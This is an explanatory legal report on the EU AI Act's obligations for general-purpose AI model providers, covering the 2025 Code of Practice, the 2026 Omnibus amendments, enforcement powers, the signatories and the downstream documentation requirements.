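# What Codes of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Contain under the EU AI Act

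## The legal obligations and the 2025 Code

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Many other companies build these models into their own software.

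Companies that supply general-purpose AI models have had duties under Chapter V since August 2025. The chapter describes each duty in a few lines and leaves much of the detail to codes of practice, which companies may choose to sign. Independent experts wrote the code covering these duties, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 ("the Code"). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, organised the drafting.

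The European Union has amended the Act once since then, in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. In Chapter V, the regulation changed only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses a code. Article 51, which classifies models, and Articles 53 and 55, which set out the duties, kept their 2024 wording.

### Which models and which companies

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes unreleased models still in research or prototyping. The provider is the person, company or public body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model.

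A company that releases an app containing its own model normally places the model on the market too, even if the model is available only through that app, according to the European Commission's questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A narrow exception covers models without systemic risk that a company uses only for internal processes, provided that no product or service for outsiders depends on them and the use does not affect individuals' rights.

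The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical threshold that companies can check their models against, based on the amount of computation used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can have decimal fractions. As an indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

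The figure combines the size of the model with the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb counts about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By that rule, a model with one billion parameters, the size that recital 98 of the Act links to significant generality, reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The consultation paper for the guidelines had proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the models below 10²³ on its reference list came from universities and research non-profits, and it did not think those models were representative of the ones the Act should cover.

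The guidelines allow for exceptions to the criterion in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold and produces text, but it is not a general-purpose model if it can do only that narrow task. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission acknowledges that training compute is an imperfect proxy and may replace it. The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

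The Act itself sets a higher threshold for models with systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is specific to what the Act calls "high-impact capabilities" in a general-purpose model. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model and pass the results on.

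A model can enter this class in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. It may have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Or the Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, because the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider can contest either result. The 10²⁵ threshold is a hundred times the 10²³ threshold. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses it when trained on those 17 trillion tokens.

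Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It had not done so when the Omnibus took effect in July 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold but it had not committed to doing so. A class meant for a handful of the most advanced models may therefore include many ordinary ones, which would then be subject to the heaviest duties in Chapter V.

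### Article 53: duties of every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the wording in force, as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 contains four duties.

Under Article 53(1)(a), a provider must draw up technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the training and testing process and the evaluation results, and the provider must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Article 53 does not specify what form the documentation must take or how long the provider must keep it.

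Point (b) covers downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model. They must receive enough information to have "a good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum information required. The Act sets no test for a good understanding and no time limit for answering questions. It also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, but has no rule for where that protection ends and a downstream provider's need to know begins.

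Point (c) requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting rights reservations under Article 4(3) of Directive (EU) 2019/790, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". EU law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the rightsholder has made such a reservation. Point (c) does not name the technologies, and the Act does not specify which website signals a developer's crawler has to recognise.

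Finally, point (d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The AI Office's template determines whether a list of broad categories is enough or the provider must list individual websites.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from points (a) and (b) if they release the model under a free and open-source licence that permits access, use, modification and distribution, and publish its parameters (including the weights), its architecture and information on its use. Under the guidelines, they must also not monetise the model. The exemption makes sense because anyone can inspect such a model, though published weights reveal little about the training data. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

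### Article 55: further duties for models with systemic risk

*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four duties that providers of models with systemic risk have in addition to those in Article 53.

They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave (point (a)). Article 55 does not specify which protocol to use, who should do the testing, how much effort they should put in, or what result should worry the provider.

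They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, from the model's development, release or use (point (b)). In one sense this is the widest duty in the chapter, because it covers what other people do with the model. But point (b) doesn't list the risks or set a level above which a risk is unacceptable, so two providers could reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model and each cite an assessment in support.

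Providers of models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (point (c)). The Act defines a serious incident, but Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days. Providers must also protect both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it against cyberattacks, to "an adequate level" (point (d)). Point (d) does not specify which attackers they have to plan for, and protection that keeps out a lone criminal may not stop a state intelligence service.

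There is a case for leaving the obligations this open, because methods for testing models change much faster than EU legislation. The Act took three years from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to its adoption in 2024, and a testing protocol written into Article 55 would probably have been obsolete before the article applied. But this openness can make it difficult for providers and the regulator to tell from the Act alone whether a provider complies. Both articles therefore let providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, though the legal effect of doing so is more limited than it may sound.

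### What a code has to cover

Article 56 contains the instructions for writing codes. They go to the AI Office and to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, and they are fairly soft: the two must "aim to ensure" that a code covers at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* page shows the four issues that paragraph 2 singles out. A code should include

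- the means of keeping the information under Article 53(1)(a) and (b) up to date as markets and technology change;
- the adequate level of detail for the summary of training content;
- the type and nature of the systemic risks at EU level, with their sources where appropriate;
- the measures and procedures for assessing and managing those risks, and for documenting that work, in proportion to how severe and how probable the risks are.

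Copyright, cybersecurity and incident reporting are not on the list. They come in only through the general reference to Articles 53 and 55, so the drafters had almost no guidance on them. The summary of training content is on the list, but Article 53(1)(d) already assigns it to a template. The Code contains no commitment on the summary, which only the Commission's template covers.

Under paragraph 3, the AI Office may invite all model providers and the national authorities to help draft the code, with support from civil society, industry, academia, downstream providers and independent experts. Paragraph 4 calls for clear objectives, commitments or measures to achieve them, and key performance indicators "as appropriate". Under paragraph 5, the AI Office should aim to have participants report regularly on their actions and the results, with lighter expectations for smaller companies.

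### How the Code came about

The AI Office ran the process but did not write the text. It appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, 13 in the end, to lead four working groups. Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, Group 2 with identifying and assessing systemic risk, Group 3 with technical safeguards, and Group 4 with internal company governance. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They included model providers, small companies, academics, safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations, whose interests conflict on several of these duties.

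The chairs published three drafts for comment, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Article 56(9) had set a deadline of 2 May 2025. It also allowed the Commission to lay down common rules itself if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the code proved inadequate. The final text was published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the May deadline and 23 days before the duties began to apply. The guidelines on scope followed on 18 July.

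The Code has three chapters, whose contents are listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Transparency and Copyright chapters, both from Group 1, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model and contain one commitment each. The Safety and Security chapter, from the other three groups, applies to providers of models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments. Each commitment states what a signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) undertakes to do, and the numbered measures under it describe how. Numbering restarts at Commitment 1 in each chapter, so "Measure 1.2" is ambiguous without the chapter name.

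The Code sets specific figures for some, but not all, of the requirements that the Act leaves open. For example, Article 55 requires providers to report incidents "without undue delay". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm, including two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure.

### Which text covers which duty, and from when

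The guidelines set out who has the duties, and the Code and the template cover how to carry them out.

| Obligation | AI Act | Text that supplies the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models and providers are covered | Articles 3, 51 and 53(2) | Commission guidelines of 18 July 2025 |
| Technical documentation for authorities | Article 53(1)(a) | Code, Transparency, Commitment 1 |
| Information for downstream providers | Article 53(1)(b) | Code, Transparency, Commitment 1 (chiefly Measure 1.2) |
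| Copyright policy | Article 53(1)(c) | Code, Copyright, Commitment 1 |
| Public summary of training content | Article 53(1)(d) | Commission template |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | Article 55(1)(a) | Code, Safety and Security, Commitment 3 (chiefly Measure 3.2) |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risk | Article 55(1)(b) | Code, Safety and Security, Commitments 1 to 5, 7, 8 and 10 |
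| Serious incidents | Article 55(1)(c) | Code, Safety and Security, Commitment 9 |
| Cybersecurity | Article 55(1)(d) | Code, Safety and Security, Commitment 6 |

The duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them. The powers it gained in August 2026 include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models already on the market when the duties began have a longer transition under Article 111(3).

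| Date | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 apply to newly released models | A model released in December 2025 must comply from its release |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines | The provider of that same model now risks a fine |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply | A model released in June 2024 has until this date |

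## What following a code changes in law

Following the Code is an accepted way for a provider to show the Commission that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, but the Commission can still conclude that the provider does not comply. EU product law usually gives more protection to companies that follow an official technical text, and some commentators have assumed that the Code gives the same protection.

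### Codes, standards, guidelines, templates and implementing acts

The usual official text in EU product law is the harmonised standard. The European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that does so gains a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume it complies until someone shows otherwise. The Commission can also make binding rules itself through an implementing act. For codes of practice, the AI Act requires the Commission to submit the implementing act to a committee of member-state representatives first.

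| Text | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What following it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, in a process that the AI Office runs | Nobody by law; signatories undertake to follow it | Compliance, if the Commission accepts the evidence |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody | Compliance, until someone shows the contrary |
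| Guidelines | The Commission | No company; the Commission bases its own enforcement on them | Nothing formally, though the company knows it shares the Commission's reading |
| Template for the training summary | The AI Office | Every provider, because Article 53(1)(d) requires the summary to follow it | That the summary has the right form; its contents may still be wrong |
| Implementing act with common rules | The Commission, after the committee's vote | Every provider it covers | Compliance with the rules it contains |

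### The rule in Articles 53(4) and 55(2)

A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gains the presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 53(4) sets these rules for the duties of every provider, and Article 55(2) repeats them for the extra duties on models with systemic risk.

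Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance only until a harmonised standard is published. The European Commission (2025) calls codes a temporary tool in its guidelines on scope. If standards are late or unsatisfactory, the Commission may adopt "common specifications" by implementing act instead. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), an article written during the drafting, pointed out that a standard could eventually supersede the entire Code.

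Providers that do not sign the Code have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain in more detail than signatories how these meet the Act. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with the Code's. For example, a company that tests its models by a different method would describe that method and argue that it satisfies Article 55(1)(a). The European Commission lists these reports among the documents that providers should submit to it, alongside notifications of new models with systemic risk and reports of serious incidents.

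The European Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A provider may lawfully decline to sign the Code, but it will probably still have to discuss its work in the Code's terms.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can join the Code or withdraw from it at any time. To join, someone with authority to bind the company signs a form. A provider may also opt out of a chapter, but then it cannot use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the duties in that chapter. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version.

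### What the amendment of July 2026 removed

Article 56(6) of the original Act also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union" (European Union, *Article 56 Codes of practice*, 2024). The Act did not define general validity, and *The AI Act's GPAI Code* found two plausible readings. The phrase might have meant only that the code was valid in every member state, as with codes of conduct under the EU's data protection law. Or approval might have worked as it does in German labour law, where the state can extend an agreement between unions and employers to every firm in a sector. On that reading, the Commission could have made a voluntary code compulsory for companies that had refused to sign it.

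The Commission never used the power for the 2025 Code, and the AI Omnibus has abolished it. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The Board previously made this assessment jointly with the AI Office and now has an advisory role.

The change left an awkward word behind. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, removes most of the doubt, since it confirms that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, where it evidently means Article 55(2).)

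### Does following the Code create a presumption of conformity?

The legislators wrote in recital 41 of the Omnibus that codes "in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". Several commentators have written that they do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) state in *Regulating AI Agents* that compliance with the Code "provides a presumption of conformity" with the corresponding requirements of the Act. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* makes the same claim about signatories to a code that the AI Office has found adequate.

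The legislators are right, and the Omnibus did not change the law on this point. Recitals explain a regulation and do not create rules, but Article 53(4) has attached the presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards since 2024. It mentions codes and standards in consecutive sentences, which may have caused the confusion. The Code's stated objectives, in the text that the European Commission published, include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The law firm DLA Piper gave clients the same reading in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

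The difference between following the Code and following a harmonised standard matters most in a dispute. Suppose a signatory has carried out every measure on model testing, but the AI Office still considers the testing too shallow. If the company had followed a harmonised standard, the AI Office would first have to rebut the presumption of conformity. Following the Code, which the Commission has accepted as adequate, is good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can weigh it against everything else it knows about the model. The practical gap may still be fairly small, because the Commission has to establish an infringement before it can fine any provider, and it would find it hard to explain why a company that had done everything in an adequate code was negligent.

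### The remaining power to impose common rules

Article 56(9) contains a separate fallback power for when a code is late or inadequate. The Omnibus amends Article 56(6) and then Article 57, so it leaves this power unchanged. The experts finished the 2025 Code in time, so only a finding of inadequacy could trigger the power now.

It is unclear whether the Commission can still set common rules if a code is found inadequate. Article 56(9) applies the deadline of 2 August 2025 only to an unfinished code. Recital 117 seems to apply it to an inadequate code as well, which would mean that the power has lapsed. However, the wording of the article should prevail over a recital, and the new Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep monitoring codes, so the power probably survives. The Omnibus also preserved a similar power, with no deadline, for codes on labelling AI-generated content under Article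 50(7), which suggests that the legislators wanted to keep common rules available in case a code fails.

### The adequacy assessment of the 2025 Code

The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Code and one day before the duties began to apply. It concluded that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, notes that the opinion left the Code open to monitoring and adaptation, and that the Board would assess the Code separately. The Board has since agreed that the Code is adequate, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page.

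An adequacy assessment concerns the text of the Code and does not certify any company. It also does not cover obligations the Code leaves out, so signatories still have to publish a summary of training content using the Commission's template.

### Powers and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use four main powers against providers of general-purpose models.

- Article 91 lets it request documents and information.
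- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, or have independent experts do so, and require the provider to give access.
- Article 93 lets it request measures from the provider. These can include safeguards against a systemic risk, limits on the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall from the market.
- Under Article 101 it can impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. In theory, a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined three-quarters of its annual revenue, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Fines must be proportionate, so the maximum matters less for the start-up than these figures suggest.

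The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the four grounds for fining a provider that acted intentionally or negligently: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request properly, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, or denying access for an evaluation. Stan notes that refusing to supply information is enough by itself for a fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

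Breaking a commitment in the Code is not one of these grounds. The Commission would have to show that the provider had also infringed the Act, though a company that committed to a measure and then ignored it would struggle to claim that it did not know what the regulator expected. Article 101 provides no basis for a separate penalty for violating the Code, although *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests that signatories may face additional penalties for violating their commitments.

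Signing a code can affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in a code. Under the guidelines, however, the Commission "may" treat those commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, and only if the company has implemented them.

For providers that adhere to the Code, the Commission also promises to focus on whether they keep to it. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the AI Office undertook not to fault signatories for violating the Act during the first year if they had not yet implemented every commitment. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026. Signing does not prevent complaints, because Article 89(2) gives any downstream provider the right to allege an infringement to the AI Office.

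The Code covers only a company's duties as a provider of models, so following it does not demonstrate compliance with the separate rules for AI systems. Many signatories also sell products built on their own models, and the Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most of those AI systems. The Office has stronger powers over these systems, including on-site inspections and daily penalty payments to force a company to cooperate.

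### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 names, plus xAI for one chapter. Some companies have joined since the start, so more have dropped off the list than the difference between the two totals.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, AI Studio Delta, Dweve, Open Hippo |
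| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused to sign | Meta |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in a LinkedIn post that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still not on the list of signatories, so it has to show by other means that it complies with every duty the Code covers.

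xAI, the developer of the Grok models, announced at the end of that month that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on it. It considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. The European Commission states that xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright through alternative adequate means. This is a revealing choice, because the chapter that xAI accepted is by far the longest and most demanding of the three.

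The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either. The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so the AI Office has to supervise these companies without the regular reporting that signatories have agreed to.

### Is the Code lawmaking by the unelected?

Critics from quite different camps have objected to how this Code came about. Put as an argument, the objection runs roughly as follows:

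1. Articles 53 and 55 are so open that whoever fills in the detail largely decides what companies have to do.
2. Companies cannot ignore the Code. The Commission checks signatories against it and expects everyone else to explain how they comply without it.
3. Nobody elected the people who wrote it. The AI Office appointed the 13 chairs and vice-chairs, and the companies they were writing rules for took part in the drafting.
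4. Rules with this much practical force need the consent of elected legislators.
5. The Code is therefore lawmaking by people with no authority to make law.

Under the Act, the Commission must adopt a delegated act to change the compute threshold for systemic risk, and either the European Parliament or the Council (the body of national governments) can block that act within three months. Neither had a comparable veto over the Code, even though the Code's contents probably matter more to a provider than the exact threshold.

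Members of Parliament who had worked on the Act made a narrower complaint. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a group including Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak alleged that the Commission had allowed late changes to the text that removed elements of public transparency and weakened the provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. In a letter that Voss posted on LinkedIn, they asked how this could respect due process when Parliament had not seen the changes, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

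The Commission replies that the Code is voluntary and "does not impose obligations". This is legally correct. Meta refused the whole Code and xAI refused two of its three chapters, and neither infringed the Act by doing so. But the reply describes practice less well, because a company that refuses has to expect more questions and has no other official text to work from.

A better answer is that Parliament chose this way of filling in the detail and later kept it. It voted for Article 56 in 2024, including the provisions that put the AI Office in charge of the process and allowed it to invite providers. In June 2026, when the Code was already finished, Parliament voted on the Omnibus and left the duties and the providers' right to rely on a code unchanged, though this does not amount to approving the Code's contents.

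Supporters can also point to the scale of the consultation, which by the European Commission's count included more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. That makes it harder for one group to control the outcome unnoticed. It does not address the members' letter, which was about what happened after the last public draft.

Industry did not get everything it wanted either. Andrews reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still considered the final version too prescriptive and beyond the scope of the Act, while civil society groups thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Benifei said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and therefore had no excuse not to uphold the Code. The complaints from both sides suggest that industry did not simply write its own rules, though they do not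 show that the balance was right.

The alternatives to a code also have democratic problems. Parliament does not vote on harmonised standards either. Private standards bodies write them with the participation of industry experts, and they have a stronger legal effect than a code. Gardhouse and colleagues class both standards and codes as industry self-governance that could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight. Common rules set by implementing act would at least require a vote by representatives of national governments.

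Under the Omnibus, the Commission can no longer make the Code compulsory for companies that rejected it, which removes the most troubling possibility behind the objection. But the abolished procedure would also have put the text to a vote of member-state representatives. The Board's opinion is now the only formal role that national governments have in judging a code.

On balance, calling the Code lawmaking goes too far, because the Court of Justice can disregard it and a provider can comply with the Act without following it. The complaint about the final weeks is stronger, and the Commission could easily address it by publishing the last draft to everyone at the same time. It could do this at the first review, due by mid-2027. But the AI Office has said it may propose a "streamlined process" for updates, which could leave even less time for outside scrutiny.

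## Documentation for the regulator and for companies that build on a model

The Transparency chapter of the Code has a single commitment, with three measures and a form. These cover the technical documentation for the authorities under Article 53(1)(a) and the information for downstream providers under Article 53(1)(b).

### Two annexes and one form

Section 1 of Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. It begins with a general description of the model: its intended tasks, the kinds of AI system it can be integrated into, its acceptable use policy, release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. It then covers how the provider built the model, including the training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption.

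Annex XII lists what downstream providers must receive, and most of it repeats Annex XI. It adds a few practical items, such as the software versions a customer needs and the maximum size of an input. It leaves out the reasons for design choices and the amounts of data, compute and energy used.

Because the two lists overlap so much, the Code puts all the items into a single Model Documentation Form and marks who should receive each one. A provider describes its licence or architecture once, and the regulator and downstream providers get the same description. The markings also keep sensitive details from downstream providers, some of which compete with the company that made the model.

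The second section of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk and covers evaluation results, adversarial testing and system architecture. These items fall under Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter rather than the Form. Providers of these models also send the AI Office a Model Report.

### What goes into the Form

| Block | Main contents | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Downstream providers |
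|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, model name and versions, release dates, any model it derives from | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and size | Type of architecture, design choices, inputs and outputs, number of parameters | Yes | Yes, except the design choices, and with a range for the number of parameters |
| Distribution and licence | Channels through which customers can get the model, and on what terms | Yes | Yes |
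| Permitted use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable systems, means of integration | Yes | Yes, plus the required hardware and software |
| Training process | Stages and methods of training, key decisions and the reasons for them | Yes | No |
| Data | Type, origin, amount, selection and cleaning of data, checks for unsuitable sources and for bias | Yes | Only type, origin and cleaning |
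| Compute | Training time, number of operations, method of measurement | Yes | No |
| Energy | Electricity used in training, and a benchmark of the compute needed to run the model | Yes | No |

The AI Office receives some figures in more detail than national authorities do. It gets training compute to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, while a national authority gets only the order of magnitude.

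Most of the descriptions have a recommended length of a few hundred words at most. In the training block, for example, a provider might write that it first trained the model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then adjusted the model using people's ratings of its answers. The data block has tick-boxes for broad sources such as web crawling, user data and licensed datasets.

The authorities receive information from the completed Form only on request. The AI Office has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request and limit it to items strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. The Code's main example of such a request is from an authority checking a high-risk AI system built on another company's model. Under Article 78, whoever receives the information must keep it confidential.

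The Form has no field for the results of the model's evaluation, although Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider's documentation to include them. The Form follows Annex XI, which mentions evaluation results only in the section on systemic risk. A provider of a model without systemic risk could therefore complete every field and still omit results that the article expressly requires. Annex XI is only a minimum, so the article's wording should prevail, and a careful provider will attach its results.

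### Measures 1.1 to 1.3

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition, reproduces the three measures in full. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must document all the information in the Form by the time it places the model on the market. It may use another layout, because only the contents are compulsory.

The signatory must update the documentation when there are "relevant changes", including new versions of the same model, and keep earlier versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model's release. New versions of the model don't restart this period. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. If a provider released a model in December 2025 and updated it in 2033, it would have to keep the replaced documentation only until December 2035.

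Under Measure 1.2, signatories must publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. The AI Office sets the deadline for its own requests. Signatories must give downstream providers the items marked for them in the Form, and downstream providers can ask for more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request except in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

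The European Commission expects providers to make the downstream documentation available without waiting for each customer to ask, so a contact address alone is not enough. Measure 1.2 also encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation.

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the documentation for quality and integrity, keep it as evidence of compliance, and protect it against unintended alterations. It encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards but does not name any. It does not require an outside check that the entries are true. To find a wrong entry, the AI Office would have to compare it with other evidence, for instance by testing the model.

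### What a downstream provider needs

Suppose a company uses a model it accesses over the internet to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act classes such tools as high-risk, so the company will have to write its own technical documentation, look for bias and, under Article 15(3), declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems to allow time for standards and support measures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), but a company designing a product now still has to plan for them.

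This company can learn from the Form whether the licence and the acceptable use policy allow recruitment, how much text the model can take in at once, and which software it needs. Some of these answers could rule out a model before the company spends any money on it. The Form is much less helpful for the company's own compliance work.

The form has no field for known limitations. A list of permitted uses shows what the provider allows, but a model permitted for recruitment may still read Hungarian CVs less reliably than English ones. According to the guidelines, however, providers of open models who want to qualify for their exemption should publish information on use that covers at least the model's capabilities and limitations. Customers of an exempt open model may therefore get a plainer account of its weaknesses than customers of a closed one.

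Evaluation results are also missing. The company still has to test its finished tool, because accuracy depends on its own instructions and data as well as on the model. But without the provider's results, it cannot easily tell whether an error comes from the model or the software around it, and many customers may repeat the same basic tests.

The Form has a field for the provider's methods of detecting biases in the training data, but the entry goes only to the authorities. This follows Annex XII, which does not list bias detection. As a result, a regulator inspecting the recruitment tool can get information that the tool's maker never saw.

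Changes to the model may be the most serious difficulty. A provider can replace the version behind an online service while the customer's own software stays the same. Measure 1.1 requires the signatory to update its documentation, but the chapter sets no notice period and does not require the signatory to alert customers before the change. A recruitment tool tested in March could behave differently in April, and its declared accuracy would then apply only to the earlier version.

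The company might also need to know whether the model marks its output as AI-generated. Mayer Brown explains that, under the Omnibus, obligations to watermark such content apply from 2 December 2026. The Form has no specific field for this either.

Measure 1.2 partly fills these gaps by letting a downstream company request the missing information if it needs it to comply. The model provider can still invoke trade secrets, though, and the company has to know what to ask for. The Form works well as a specification sheet, but a downstream company with duties of its own will usually need more information than it contains. Adding fields for known limitations and evaluation results would take most model providers little work, since many already publish such material when they release a model.

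Signatories do not have to publish the Form, so nobody outside the AI Office can measure how completely they fill it in. The nearest measure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), which scored major developers out of 100 on what they publicly disclose about their models and practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney both scored 14. The companies were least open about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release.

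The 2025 edition added new indicators and new companies, so part of the fall in scores reflects a harder test. A company with a low public score may still have good confidential documentation. But the index suggests that most companies will not volunteer this information, and that customers who want it will need a right to request it.

### Complaints to the AI Office

If a model provider refuses to answer, a downstream provider can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). The complaint must include the model provider's contact point, the facts, the provisions concerned, and the reasons the complainant believes the model provider infringed them. It may also include other relevant information, such as test results the complainant gathered itself.

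If a signatory refuses to answer within 14 days, that would be useful evidence, but the complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, most likely of Article 53(1)(b). A customer of a non-signatory such as Meta can also complain, but cannot rely on the 14-day limit and would have to show that the provider's documentation was inadequate under the Act's general standard.

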